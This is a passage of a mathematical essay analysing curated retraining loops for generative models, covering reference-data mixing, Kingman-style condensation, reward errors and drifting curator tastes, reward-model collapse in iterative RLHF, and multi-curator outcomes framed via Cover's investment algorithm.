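For unlimited K, Zhao and colleagues found the limit explicitly. The selection weight is now u(x) divided by the average of u. Writing c for that average at the limit, a distribution that the update leaves unchanged must satisfy

p(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) p(x) u(x)/c

and solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = α p_ref(x) / ( 1 − (1 − α) u(x)/c )

The constant c is the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. There is at most one such value, because raising c lowers every probability.

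The table shows the limits for the two-output example.

| Reference share α | K = 2 | K = 4 | Unlimited K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 16.3% | 25.1% | 34.4% |
| 20% | 55.6% | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| 10% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 85.9% |

Without reference data, every entry would be 100%. The bad output keeps a substantial share even when 90% of the data is curated.

The explicit limit exists only if

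α × E_ref[ M / (M − u) ] > 1

where E_ref is the average over the reference data. If the maximisers have positive reference probability, this average is infinite and any positive α is enough. That makes the finite-K threshold look odd, since (K − 1)/K approaches 100% as K grows, yet with unlimited K a reference share of 1% can suffice. Zhao and colleagues list the true dependence on K as an open question.

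### Why the proof needs another distance

The bound K(1 − α) is useless when K is infinite. If the rewards span a range R, there is a simple replacement: with unlimited K, one round of curation increases total variation distance by a factor of at most e^R. The contraction argument then works for α > 1 − e^(−R), or 63% for R = 1. (Wei and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every K, but their factor is 139 for rewards between −1 and 1, where e^R is only 7.4.)

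With less reference data, the total variation distance between two models can grow. In the two-output example with α = 0.1, if one model produces the good output 1% of the time and another 2% of the time, a round with unlimited K raises those shares to 3.4% and 5.7%. The distance grows from 0.010 to 0.023, even though both models' shares converge to 85.9% over further rounds.

Zhao and colleagues therefore use the Hilbert projective metric, which compares the ratios between two distributions:

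d(p, q) = log( largest value of p(x)/q(x) ) − log( smallest value of p(x)/q(x) )

Multiplying p or q by a constant doesn't change this distance. Curation therefore leaves it unchanged, because it multiplies both distributions by the same function u and then divides each by a constant, its average of u. That division is the only nonlinear step in the update. Adding the same reference data to both distributions then pulls all the ratios towards one, so no round can increase the distance. With two outputs, the distance is the difference in log odds, and in the example it falls from 0.70 to 0.54.

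Zhao and colleagues show that the distance to the limit goes to zero, which implies convergence in total variation and KL divergence. Their theorem doesn't state a rate, but an inequality in the proof implies that the distance eventually shrinks geometrically. They also assume that u is bounded away from zero, and that the first model's probability of any output is at most a fixed multiple of that output's probability in the reference data.

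### What the mixed loop maximises

The purely curated loop with unlimited K gives the same models as KL-regularised RLHF. The mixed loop with unlimited K also maximises something, but with a different penalty. Each round raises

F(p) = (1 − α) log E_p[e^r] − α KL(p_ref‖p)

This follows because the loop is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. In this view, the loop fits p to a set of observations, a share α of which are reference outputs recorded in full. In the rest, p produced an output and a reviewer approved it with probability proportional to e^r, but nobody recorded the output. Apart from constants, the average log-likelihood of these observations is F(p).

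EM alternates between using the current model to work out what the missing outputs probably were and refitting the model to the completed data. Given that the reviewer approved an output, the probability that it was x is pₜ(x) e^r(x) / Eₜ[e^r], which is also the distribution of the curator's picks. Refitting by maximum likelihood is the same as the loop's training step.

To see directly that F never falls, write qₜ for the distribution of the picks. The logarithm is concave, so for any model p

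log E_p[e^r] ≥ E_qₜ[ log( p(x) e^r(x) / qₜ(x) ) ]

with equality at p = pₜ. Replacing log E_p[e^r] in F by the right-hand side gives a lower bound on F that touches it at the current model. Apart from constants, this lower bound is the training objective, so pₜ₊₁ maximises it, and F rises by at least KL(pₜ₊₁‖pₜ). F is also concave in p, so the loop can't get stuck at a lesser peak. In the two-output example with α = 0.5, F rises from 0.079 at the reference distribution to 0.152 at the limit.

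Dividing F by 1 − α makes it easier to compare with RLHF:

log E_p[e^r] − (α/(1 − α)) KL(p_ref‖p)

The weight α/(1 − α), which is 1/λ in Ferbach and colleagues' notation, replaces β. The reward term is the logarithm of the average of e^r instead of the average of r. Ferbach and colleagues argue that their two bounds make the mixed loop resemble RLHF. It does, but its KL divergence has the arguments in the opposite order, so its penalty discourages different things from RLHF's.

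RLHF's penalty, KL(p‖p_ref), is heavy for producing outputs that the reference rarely produces, but light for dropping outputs. The mixed loop's penalty, KL(p_ref‖p), does the opposite. If a model starts at p_ref, moves half of its probability to an output that occurs once in a billion reference samples, and halves the probability of everything else, KL(p‖p_ref) is 9.7, while KL(p_ref‖p) is only 0.69.

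The difference also appears in milder cases, such as three outputs with rewards 0, 1 and 2 that are equally common in the reference data. For this example, the table compares the mixed loop's limit (α = 0.5, unlimited K) with the RLHF solution that has the same average reward.

| Reward | Reference | Mixed loop, α = 0.5 | RLHF, β = 1.54 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.3% | 18.5% | 15.2% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
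| 2 | 33.3% | 58.9% | 55.7% |

The mixed loop keeps more of the worst output and more of the best, at the expense of the middle one.

### Kingman's model of mutation

An earlier section compared a round of curation to a generation of reproduction without mutation, and mixing in reference data adds the mutation. Kingman (1978), in *A simple model for the balance between selection and mutation*, studied a large population in which a mutant's fitness is independent of its parent's, whereas most earlier models had treated mutation as a small change in fitness. Mutation in Kingman's model destroys what evolution has built up, like a collapsing house of cards.

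In Kingman's model, a fraction 1 − α of each generation descends from the previous one in proportion to fitness, and the remaining fraction α consists of mutants whose fitness comes from a fixed distribution. If fitness is u/M and the mutants are the reference data, this is the mixed loop with unlimited K, except that Kingman tracked the distribution of fitness instead of the individual outputs.

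Kingman proved that the distribution converges for every α between 0 and 1, including cases where Zhao and colleagues' condition fails. In the form given by Yuan (2020), in *Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities*, the theorem depends on the same average as that condition. Write v = u/M, where M is now the highest value of u that either the first model or the reference data can produce, and let

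A = E_ref[ 1 / (1 − v) ]

If αA ≥ 1, the loop converges in total variation to the limit that Zhao and colleagues found. If αA < 1, it converges to

α p_ref(x) / (1 − v(x)), plus a probability of 1 − αA concentrated at v = 1

In this second case, a positive share of the model's outputs gathers at the top reward, even though neither the first model nor the reference data gave that exact reward any probability. Mathematicians call this condensation, after the physics of very cold gases, in which a large fraction of the particles settle into the lowest energy state.

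For example, suppose v has density 2(1 − v) in the reference data, so outputs become rarer towards the top. Then A = 2, and condensation happens whenever α is below 0.5. With α = 0.2, 60% of the probability ends up at the top. The remaining 40% is spread evenly over all values of v, because the factor 1/(1 − v) cancels the 1 − v in the reference density.

*Another path to Kingman model for the balance between mutation and selection* (Hénard, 2024) gives a shorter proof based on Yuan's ideas. The proof compares the original population with one in which everyone starts at the top fitness. The second population's average fitness can only fall, and is always at least as high as the original's. Hénard also shows that under condensation the average of v converges to 1 − α, which is 80% in the example.

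Convergence is weaker in this case. The model converges to its limit in total variation below any fixed v less than 1, but not over the full range, because v = 1 still has probability zero in every finite round. KL(pₜ‖p_ref) grows without bound, while KL(p_ref‖pₜ) never exceeds log 5 ≈ 1.61. The mixed loop's penalty therefore does little to prevent condensation.

### How much variety reference data preserves

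Condensation requires A to be finite, so outputs near the maximum reward must be rare enough. If the reference probability that an output's reward is within ε of the maximum is proportional to ε^a, then a must be greater than 1.

Take the Gaussian case from the section on convergence speed, with p₀ as the reference. There a = d/2, so the condition holds in three or more dimensions. Expanding 1/(1 − v) as a series and averaging each term gives

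A = 1 + 2^(−d/2) + 3^(−d/2) + 4^(−d/2) + …

This sum is infinite for d = 1 and d = 2, so no condensation occurs in those cases. It is 2.61 for d = 3, where condensation occurs if α is below 38%, and 1.04 for d = 10, where it occurs if α is below 96%. When d = 10 and half the data is reference data, 48% of the model's probability condenses onto the single best point, and the other 52% is distributed much like the reference data.

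In high dimensions, reference data preserve variety within roughly their own share of the outputs, and nearly everything else collapses as it would without them. They therefore protect variety less than the convergence theorems suggest. This result applies to unlimited K and a reward with a single peak. For finite K, a loop that starts at p_ref can't condense if the curated share is below 1/K, because the ratio pₜ/p_ref then stays bounded.

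The collapse also takes time. Dereich and Mörters (2012), in *Emergence of condensation in Kingman's model of selection and mutation*, showed that after t rounds the condensate is a narrow wave of probability at a distance of order 1/t below the top, with the shape of a gamma distribution with parameter a. They assume that the first model puts much less probability near the top than the reference data does, but the same shape appears if the first model is the reference distribution.

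After t rounds, the wave's v is on average about a/t below the maximum, the same rate as in the purely curated loop. In the example with density 2(1 − v), a = 2, so after 100 rounds the condensing outputs are about 2% below the maximum. In the Gaussian case with thousands of dimensions, the collapse would take thousands of rounds.

### Good outputs that the reference data lack

Kingman's limit depends on the first model only through the highest reward it can produce. This matters if the first model can produce something with a higher reward than anything in the reference data.

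Suppose all reference data have reward 0, and the first model occasionally produces an output with reward g > 0. With unlimited candidates (K), each round multiplies this output's share by about (1 − α)e^g while it is rare, where α is the reference share. The output survives if that factor is above one and disappears otherwise. If half the training data is reference data, g must exceed 0.69. An output with g = 1 then settles at 20.9% of the model's outputs, and one with g = 0.5 disappears. With only two candidates, even the output with g = 1 disappears unless the reference share is below 32%.

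In real training, the share of reference data will vary from round to round. Yuan extended Kingman's theorem to shares drawn independently at random each round. The model then keeps fluctuating, but the probabilities of its possible states converge. In the example with reward-0 reference data, the better output survives only if g exceeds the average of log(1/(1 − α)).

Fluctuation therefore makes it harder for the rare output to survive. If α is 10% or 90% with equal probability, the gap must exceed 1.20, although the average share is still 50%. The output with a gap of 1 would survive if α stayed at 50%, but not if it fluctuated this way.

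### Experiments with real data in the mix

Ferbach and colleagues repeated their experiments on points in a plane with equal amounts of real and curated data (λ = 1). They report that the real data kept the loop stable and that density still increased in high-reward regions. This fits the formula, which implies that in the example with eight equally common clusters, if K = 2 and the curator always prefers points from one cluster, that cluster should settle at 35% instead of taking over.

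In another experiment, the loop ran on CIFAR-10 with λ = 1/2, so two thirds of the training data were real photographs. The reward was again 15 times the classifier's confidence. The average reward rose and then levelled off, and the ten classes stayed about equally common. The Fréchet inception distance varied much less than in the purely curated runs, and precision rose again.

Ferbach and colleagues connect the stable class shares to their bound on the reward, but that bound doesn't involve classes. The floor on each output's probability explains the shares better. The photographs are evenly divided among the classes, so with exact training no class could fall below 6.7% or rise above 40%, whatever the curator did.

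The actual shares should be much closer together than that. Suppose one class has a reward 0.75 higher than the others, as in the earlier example. Without real data, its share would eventually reach 100%. With two thirds real data and unlimited K, it would settle at about 16.5%, and the others at 9.3% each. The distance to that limit would roughly halve every round, which also fits how early the reward levelled off.

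The run may not test the finite-K theorems. At a reference share of two thirds, the KL bound and the convergence theorem apply only to K = 2, and K is unknown here too. If K was 20, the theorems would have required more than 95% real data, and the run would suggest that the loop can be stable well below the proven threshold, as it is in the two-output example.

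## How sensitive is the outcome to errors and drift in the reward?

The results so far assume that the curator applies the same reward in every contest and every round. In practice, judgements vary from moment to moment, a reward model can make the same mistake every time, and people's tastes can shift towards what they see. Random variation mostly slows convergence, but the effect of a repeated mistake builds up over the rounds, and a shift in taste can change which outputs win.

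### Random noise in the curator's judgement

Luce's rule already makes the curator's choices random. Zhao and colleagues add a second source of randomness. In every contest, each candidate's reward becomes r(x) + ε, where ε is a fresh random number whose distribution may depend on x. With an unlimited pool of candidates, the selection weight is then

H(x) = Q(x) / E[Q], where Q(x) = e^r(x) × (average of e^ε for output x)

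The loop therefore maximises Q instead of e^r. If ε has the same distribution for every output, the average of e^ε is a constant that cancels, and the loop behaves as if there were no noise. For finite K, Zhao and colleagues prove that such noise leaves the limit p∞ unchanged.

Equal noise slows the loop when K is small. In the two-output example with K = 2, the rewards are 1 and 0 and the good output starts at 10%. If ε is normal with variance 1, the curator picks the good output over the bad one 67.5% of the time instead of 73.1%, and its share rises to 13.2% after one round instead of 14.2%.

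Noise can change which picture wins if its variance differs between pictures. If ε is normal with mean zero and variance s², the average of e^ε is e^(s²/2), so the effective reward is r + s²/2. Suppose picture A always has reward 1, while picture B's reward is normal with mean 0.8 and variance 1. With unlimited K, their effective rewards are 1 and 1.3, and B takes over. This happens because the pool contains many copies of B, and the few that the curator scores very highly gain more than the low-scoring ones lose.

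With only two candidates, A wins instead. Because the noise is symmetric, the picture with the higher average reward wins most of their comparisons, so A wins 54% of them and B disappears. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their convergence theorem for finite K holds when the noise is uneven. It doesn't for K = 2, because the loop in this example converges to A, which has the lower Q. The outcome also depends on K, since with ten candidates B's share grows by about 14% per round while B is rare.

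Zhao and colleagues say the noise covers both differences between people and one person's inconsistency. But the noise is independent for each candidate, even for two copies of the same picture in one contest. This models passing moods better than lasting differences in taste, because someone who loves watercolours will favour all the watercolours in a contest.

### A slightly wrong reward

Now suppose the curator makes the same error Δ(x) in every round, using r(x) + Δ(x) instead of r(x), with |Δ(x)| ≤ δ for all x. Zhao and colleagues measure the total variation distance between the resulting model and the one that the correct reward would produce.

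Without reference data, the two limits can have no outputs in common (a distance of 1) however small δ is, provided the first model gives positive probability to near-ties, meaning outputs whose reward is below the maximum by at most δ. The proof constructs an error that raises the rewards of these outputs to the maximum and lowers those of the true maximisers by δ. The loop converges to the maximisers of the reward that the curator actually uses, so it keeps the near-tied outputs and drops the true maximisers.

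For example, suppose picture A has a reward of 5, picture B has 4.999, and all other pictures have much lower rewards. If errors lower A's reward by 0.001 and raise B's by 0.001, their order reverses, and the final model produces only B instead of only A.

Small errors do no such damage when there are no near-ties. If every other output's reward is at least g below the maximum, an error smaller than g/2 can't lift any of them to the top. Arbitrarily small errors can do this damage only if the first model produces non-maximal outputs with rewards arbitrarily close to the maximum. That condition holds in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment with a flat reward inside a disc, because the reward falls continuously outside the edge. A tiny error could make the loop converge to a thin ring around the disc instead of the disc.

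Exact ties are fragile too, since an error that favours one of the tied outputs by any amount eventually removes the others.

This instability affects which outputs survive much more than how good they are. If x has the highest reward according to the mistaken curator, its true reward is at least r_max − 2δ, since the error can raise x's reward by at most δ and lower a true maximiser's by at most δ. The final model is therefore nearly as good by the true reward as it would be without the error. Whether the change in outputs matters depends on what the reward leaves out; for example, two pictures with almost equal appeal might show quite different people.

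### How long a small error takes to matter

The theorem compares limits, but small errors take a long time to affect the model. With unlimited K, a reward gap of 0.001 multiplies the odds between two outputs by e^0.001 each round, so it takes 1,000 rounds to multiply them by e. With K = 2, it takes about 2,000 rounds.

We can bound the difference between the correct and mistaken loops after t rounds. With unlimited K and no reference data, the error changes the log odds between any two outputs by at most 2δt. Two distributions whose log odds differ by at most that much satisfy

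total variation distance ≤ tanh(δt/2)

For δ = 0.001, this is 0.01 after 20 rounds and 0.46 after 1,000. Errors this small therefore don't matter in any loop that developers have run, since 20 rounds is a long experiment. KL-regularised RLHF is equally sensitive, because t rounds correspond to β = 1/t and a reward error Δ enters the RLHF solution as Δ/β.

Large errors are a more practical worry. If a reward model mistakenly gives a defective output a reward that is 1 higher than every other output's, that output can grow from one in a million to a majority in 14 rounds, as calculated earlier for unlimited K.

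### How much reference data helps

With enough reference data, the error can't build up indefinitely. When the reference share α is above (K − 1)/K, Zhao and colleagues prove that in every round, and in the limit, the distance between the correct and mistaken models is at most

δ K(1 − α) / ( 4 (1 − K(1 − α)) )

The proof adds up the error introduced in each round. Changing every reward by at most δ changes H by at most Kδ/2, so it moves the next model by at most K(1 − α)δ/4. Each later round multiplies any existing difference by at most K(1 − α), which is below one. Summing the resulting geometric series gives the bound.

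With K = 2 and α = 0.75, the bound is δ/4, so a reward error of 0.1 can shift at most 2.5% of the model's probability, however long the loop runs. In the two-output example, the actual shift is about 0.03δ.

A tighter bound holds for more than two candidates. Given the same set of candidates, the correct and mistaken curators' choice probabilities differ by at most δ/2 in total variation, for any K. Using this in the same proof replaces K(1 − α)/4 with (1 − α)/2, which halves the bound for K = 4.

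A smaller reference share gives an error longer to accumulate. Suppose the reference data contain two outputs equally often and their rewards differ by a small amount g. With unlimited K, each round of curation adds g to their log odds, and mixing in the reference data then multiplies the log odds by about 1 − α. They settle at

g (1 − α)/α

This is the effect of (1 − α)/α rounds without reference data. For g = 0.001, a reference share of 1% keeps the split at about 52.5% to 47.5%, while the purely curated loop would eventually produce only one of the two.

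Zhao and colleagues also prove stability for unlimited K, meaning that the largest distance over all rounds goes to zero as δ does. They give no rate, and they require the condition for their explicit limit to hold for all slightly altered rewards too. That condition excludes condensation. In the ten-dimensional Gaussian example with half reference data, 48% of the probability condenses at the best point. A tiny error that moves that point would move this probability with it, so reference data alone doesn't guarantee stability.

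### When tastes follow the model

A fixed error at least pushes in the same direction every round. Wei and colleagues study a reward that changes in response to the model. Each output x has a feature vector φ(x) of length one, which might describe its subject or style. The curator's taste is a vector w of length at most one, and the reward is their inner product:

r(x) = w · φ(x)

As before, the curator chooses in proportion to e^(τr). After each round, the taste moves towards the average features of the new model's outputs:

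w_next = (1 − κ) w + κ × (average of φ(x) over the new model's outputs)

The adaptation rate κ says how quickly tastes change. (Wei and colleagues call it β, which here already stands for the KL penalty.)

Without reference data, this system has at least one equilibrium for every possible output. If the model produces only x and the curator's taste is exactly φ(x), neither changes further, even if the curator disliked x at the start. Under a fixed reward, the loop moves away from such an output as soon as the model also produces a better one.

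The model's initial output probabilities can override the curator's preference. Suppose there are two outputs, A and B, with perpendicular feature vectors. The model initially produces A 90% of the time, but the curator slightly prefers B, by a reward gap of 0.2. Let τ = 1 and K be unlimited.

| Adaptation rate κ | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed taste) | B passes 50% after 11 rounds and takes over |
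| 0.01 | B passes 50% after 15 rounds and takes over |
| 0.5 | The curator prefers A after one round, and A takes over |

With κ = 0.5, the curator sees mostly A and comes to like it before selection has made B common. A curator with a fixed taste would have made B common from the same initial share of 10%.

Wei and colleagues prove a local version of this lock-in. If the model already produces mostly x and the curator's taste is already close to φ(x), the probability of all other outputs shrinks geometrically. The starting conditions are strict. When all feature vectors are perpendicular and τ = 5, x must make up more than 87.5% of outputs with unlimited K, and over 99.99% with K = 2. The theorem therefore applies to an output that already dominates, and does little to predict which output will dominate from an even start. It also requires the other outputs to have different features from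 x, because outputs with the same features always have the same reward and curation can't favor one over another.

### One equilibrium, with enough reference data

Reference data can remove this dependence on the starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and the taste converge to a single joint equilibrium if

(1 − α) (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

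L_p bounds how much one round of curation can magnify the difference between two models, and L_w bounds how much a difference between two tastes can change the distribution of picks. When the condition holds, every round brings any two starting points closer together, as measured by a distance that combines the differences between their models and between their tastes.

For τ = 5, the value in Wei and colleagues' main experiments, the constants L_p + 2L_w sum to about 1.07 × 10^10, so the curated share would have to stay below 9.4 × 10^(−11), or less than a millionth of an image in a training set of 5,000.

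Much smaller constants follow from results above. Zhao and colleagues' proof of convergence shows that one round magnifies the difference between two models by a factor of at most K, so K can replace L_p. For the other constant, changing w by a distance d changes every value of τr by at most τd. By the argument used to tighten the stability bound, this changes the distribution of picks by at most τd/2, so τ/2 can replace L_w. The rest of Wei and colleagues' proof still works, and the condition becomes

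(1 − α) (K + τ) < 1

With τ = 5, this allows a curated share of up to 14% for K = 2 and 11% for K = 4. For unlimited K, e^(2τ) replaces K, and the limit is 0.0045%.

### Experiments with changing tastes

Wei and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10. In each round, a flow-matching model generated 10,000 images and a simulated curator selected 5,000. They then fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on 5,000 images, either all curated or partly real. The features were a classifier's class probabilities, rescaled to length one. The main runs used τ = 5, unlimited K and κ = 0.01.

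When the curator initially liked only airplanes and there were no real images, airplanes rose from about 10% of outputs to over 95% in 20 rounds. A curator who initially liked only cats drove the model towards cats. With 90% real images, the classes stayed nearly equally common in both cases.

These runs provide little evidence about the effect of changing tastes, because the tastes hardly changed. With κ = 0.01, the initial taste still has a weight of 82% after 20 rounds. A curator with a fixed preference for airplanes would also have produced a model that makes airplanes. Both models in the two purely curated runs started out producing all ten classes, and the runs ended differently because their curators started with different tastes.

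The runs with 90% real images don't test uniqueness either. They fall far outside Wei and colleagues' condition and also outside the weaker one derived above. The real images alone explain why the classes stayed balanced. With exact training, each class keeps at least 9% of the outputs, and even the curator's favourite can't exceed 19%. The tastes in the two runs were still far apart at the end, so these runs couldn't show whether the tastes would eventually converge.

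Other runs varied one setting at a time. With κ = 0.3, the airplane-lover's taste first drifted towards the model's mixed output, which weakened selection. Airplanes still became more common, and as they did, the taste moved back towards them and selection strengthened again. Fast adaptation delayed lock-in here but did not prevent it.

The trained models sometimes moved much more slowly than the theory predicts. At τ = 5 with unlimited K, one exact round would raise airplanes from 10% to 94%. Even if the curator could select each image only once, so that a class could at most double its share per round, four rounds would take airplanes past 95%. At τ = 1, exact training would bring airplanes to about 69% in three rounds, but Wei and colleagues report that the classes stayed close to balanced. The theory fits better when half the images are real. Airplanes then levelled off at around 50%,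 against the 55% given by the formula for a fixed taste.

Similar runs with other models had the same broad outcome. A diffusion model reached 58% to 59% airplanes after ten rounds in each of three repetitions. GPT-2, a small language model, generated over 90% sports news after ten rounds when the curator preferred sports. But GPT-2 didn't reproduce the mix of topics in its training data even when all the data was real, so its topic shares are a less reliable test of the theory.

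### Choosing the reference data

Wei and colleagues also propose choosing the reference data to protect particular kinds of output as cheaply as possible. In one test, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the outputs, even though the curator preferred airplanes. They assumed that images of these four classes were the most expensive to collect.

If each class has its own feature, their condition reduces to the floor from the previous section. A class that makes up a share q of the reference data keeps at least αq of the outputs, where α is the reference share. Keeping four classes at 8% each therefore requires a reference share of at least 32%. Their search gave a share of 33%, with almost all of the reference data divided equally among the four classes. After 20 rounds, each of the four classes made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the outputs. Evenly mixed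 real data at a reference share of 50% had a slightly lower cost but left all four classes below 8%. A share of 80% kept them at 8% or more, but at about one and a half times the cost.

This floor holds in every round, whatever the curator prefers, so the method doesn't depend on the strict condition for a unique equilibrium. But it protects only what the designer includes in the reference data. That data contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so those classes could still disappear.

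### Reward models that learn from the loop

The reward can also change while people's preferences stay the same, if developers keep retraining a reward model on the latest outputs. Developers often do this in iterative RLHF to correct the reward model's mistakes before the generative model can exploit them. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this retraining can fail.

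In their account, the generative model moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining the reward model may correct those ratings, but by then the generative model has moved to other outputs for which the reward model has little training data. They call this failure alignment collapse.

They trace the problem to a missing term in the training objective. Changing the generative model changes the data used to train the next reward model, and hence future rewards, but standard training treats the reward model as fixed. Suppose, for example, that the reward model minimises squared error on the current outputs, includes a constant term and has no regularisation. After retraining, its errors average to zero over those outputs, so the average predicted reward equals the average true reward. Training that took the retraining into account would therefore maximise the true reward,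 and an output would gain nothing from a temporary overestimate.

Gauthier and colleagues add back an approximation of the missing term, which lowers the scores of outputs that the reward model overrates and raises the scores of those it underrates. Calculating this correction directly requires the true reward, so they also test a version that estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in its last update.

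In a ten-dimensional test problem with a known true reward, standard training approached the best point at first but collapsed before reaching it, while training with the correction reached it. The reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on only the latest 50 samples. Enlarging the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse without any correction. Keeping all past samples also brought standard training close to the best point, although increasing the number kept from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help. The collapse in this test therefore depended on a reward model that was too small or trained on too few past samples, and it isn't an inevitable result of retraining the reward model.

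Their language-model experiment is close to a curated retraining loop. For each prompt, a Llama model with about a billion parameters generated eight answers, the reward model picked its highest-scoring answer, and the language model trained on that answer by maximum likelihood. The reward model then learned from a comparison between the chosen answer and a reference answer. A frozen copy of the language model replaced the human judge, so the "true" preferences also came from a model.

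After 500 prompts, another language model compared the resulting models' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The version whose correction used the true preferences beat standard training 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The version that estimated the correction won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. These comparisons suggest that the correction helps, but they don't show that standard training made the model worse than it was at the start.

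The theory behind the correction also assumes that the reward model's training loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption failed at all 81 points they checked during training on the ten-dimensional problem. At most of these points, the approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the theoretical formula, which may explain why it worked anyway.

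## What happens with several curators or several models?

All the rewards so far, including those that drift, belonged to a single curator. Real crowds contain lasting disagreements: some users want photographs and others want watercolours. Suppose that group i judges a share q_i of the contests, and that whoever judges a contest applies their group's reward r_i to all K candidates. Without reference data, the update is then

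pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) W(x), where W(x) = q₁H₁(x) + q₂H₂(x) + …

H_i is the selection weight under reward r_i. With unlimited K it equals u_i(x)/Eₜ[u_i], where u_i = e^r_i.

### When each group keeps its favourites

Falahati and colleagues analyse this loop for two groups and unlimited K. They define each group's near-best set as the outputs whose reward is within ε of that group's maximum. They assume that the two sets don't overlap and that the first model gives both positive probability.

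Their proof that the model concentrates on these two sets also assumes that, in every round, W stays below some constant ρ < 1 for every output outside them. The total probability of those outputs is then multiplied by at most ρ each round, so concentration follows almost directly from the assumption. One can't check the assumption from the rewards alone, because W depends on the current model. Early rounds will often violate it, since a mediocre output gains probability while most others are worse. The proof still works if the assumption holds from some later round onwards.

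How the two sets divide the probability depends on what Falahati and colleagues call leakage, which is how much each group also likes the other's favourites. If group 1's reward on group 2's set is lower than its maximum by at least Δ₁ − ε, let κ₁ = e^(−(Δ₁ − 2ε)), and define κ₂ likewise. Write q for group 1's share of the contests. In the long run, group 1's set holds between

(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂)

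of the probability. Both ends approach q as the gaps grow. If q lies between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂, neither set disappears.

The variance of the reward then also stays above zero. If group 1's set ends up with a share a, the variance of r_i is at least a(1 − a)(Δ_i − 2ε)², provided Δ_i exceeds 2ε. In the single-reward loop of Ferbach and colleagues, the variance of the reward always falls to zero.

### An investment algorithm

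Cover (1984) gave a more general result from finance in *An algorithm for maximizing expected log investment return*. An investor divides money among stocks with random returns and wants the highest expected logarithm of the total return. The algorithm replaces each stock's share of the portfolio with the share it would have, on average, after one period of trading.

This is the same formula as the loop with unlimited K. Each output is a stock, and its probability is the money held in it. Each group is a state of the market that occurs with probability q_i, and u_i(x) is the return on stock x in that state. The loop therefore maximises

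F(p) = q₁ log E_p[u₁] + q₂ log E_p[u₂] + …

*Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations* (2026) restates Cover's convergence result that the objective rises to its maximum if the investor starts with some money in every stock. For the loop, this result covers any finite set of outputs that the first model can produce, without assumptions about near-best sets or leakage.

F never falls, because each round raises it by at least KL(pₜ₊₁‖pₜ), which is never negative. A round multiplies each group's average u_i by the average of W over that group's own picks. Since the logarithm is concave, the log of this factor is at least the average of log W over those picks. Summing over the groups with weights q_i shows that F rises by at least the average of log W over all picks, which is KL(pₜ₊₁‖pₜ).

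In the limit, W equals one for every surviving output and is at most one for all others. Each group's average e^r converges to a value that depends only on which outputs the first model can produce, not on their probabilities. Those probabilities can still affect the mix of surviving outputs. For example, two outputs that every group rates identically stay in their original proportion to each other.

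The condition on W also limits how many outputs survive. W is a weighted sum of the groups' ratings, with one weight per group, and it must equal one for each surviving output. With M groups there are only M weights to adjust, so apart from coincidences and ties, at most M different outputs can survive. Two groups with conflicting tastes can therefore preserve at most two outputs, and sometimes only one.

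Mixing in reference data is like adding one curator for each output in the data, who accepts only that output and always finds it in an unlimited pool. Each of these curators adds a fixed amount to its output's share every round, exactly as reference data would. Reference data can therefore preserve much more variety than a second curator with ordinary preferences.

### What a minority gets

Suppose there are two outputs, A and B. Group 1 gives A an e^r of 4 and B an e^r of 1, and group 2 does the reverse. If A's share of the outputs is a, then

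F = q log(1 + 3a) + (1 − q) log(4 − 3a)

This is highest at a = (5q − 1)/3, or at 0 if that value is negative and 1 if it is above 1. Two groups of equal size each get half the outputs. A group that judges 40% of the contests gets 33% of the outputs, one that judges 30% gets 17%, and one that judges 20% or less gets none.

A small group's favourite, A, disappears because the majority votes against it. When A is rare, each round multiplies its share by about 4q + (1 − q)/4, where q is the fraction of contests the group judges. This factor is below one if q is below 20%. Stronger preferences lower that threshold, to 0.7% if the reward gap is 5 instead of log 4 ≈ 1.39.

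Falahati and colleagues' bounds are consistent with this example but loose. For a 30% group, the bounds allow any share of the outputs from 7% to 40%, and they guarantee survival only for groups above 25%.

Falahati and colleagues also interpret the split as a Nash bargaining solution. In game theory, this is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. They take each group's fallback to be a model that makes only the other group's favourites, and weight the gains by the groups' shares of the contests. If group 1's favourites make up a share s of the outputs, the gains are proportional to s and 1 − s, so the product is proportional to

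s^q (1 − s)^(1−q)

and is highest at s = q, whatever the rewards are. The loop approaches this split only as leakage vanishes. In the example, the bargaining solution gives a 30% group 30% of the outputs, while the loop gives it 17%.

Cover's objective can be interpreted as a bargaining problem, and the interpretation is exact for any gap. With two groups, maximising F is the same as maximising E_p[u₁]^q E_p[u₂]^(1−q), a weighted Nash product in which each group's utility is its average e^r and its fallback is zero. A fallback of zero is hard to interpret as a real outcome, though, because e^r is always positive.

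### When a compromise wins

Suppose there is also a third output, C, with an e^r of c for both groups, and the groups are equally large. If the model produces A and B half the time each, each group's average e^r is 2.5, so C grows if c is above 2.5. If the model produces only C, then A and B have W = 2.5/c, which is below 1 when c is above 2.5, so they can't regrow. The loop therefore collapses onto C if c is above 2.5 and keeps A and B if it is below.

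If c = 3 and C starts at 10% of the outputs, with A and B sharing the rest equally, each round multiplies C's odds by 1.2. C first exceeds half of the outputs in round 13.

Unequal groups can produce a mixture. If group 1 judges 70% of the contests and c = 2.8, the loop ends with 39% A, 61% C (the compromise) and no B (the minority's favourite).

The assumption that W stays below one outside the near-best sets excludes these cases. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the analysis should treat such a compromise as an additional set. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that disagreement prevents collapse, since a good enough compromise still leads to it.

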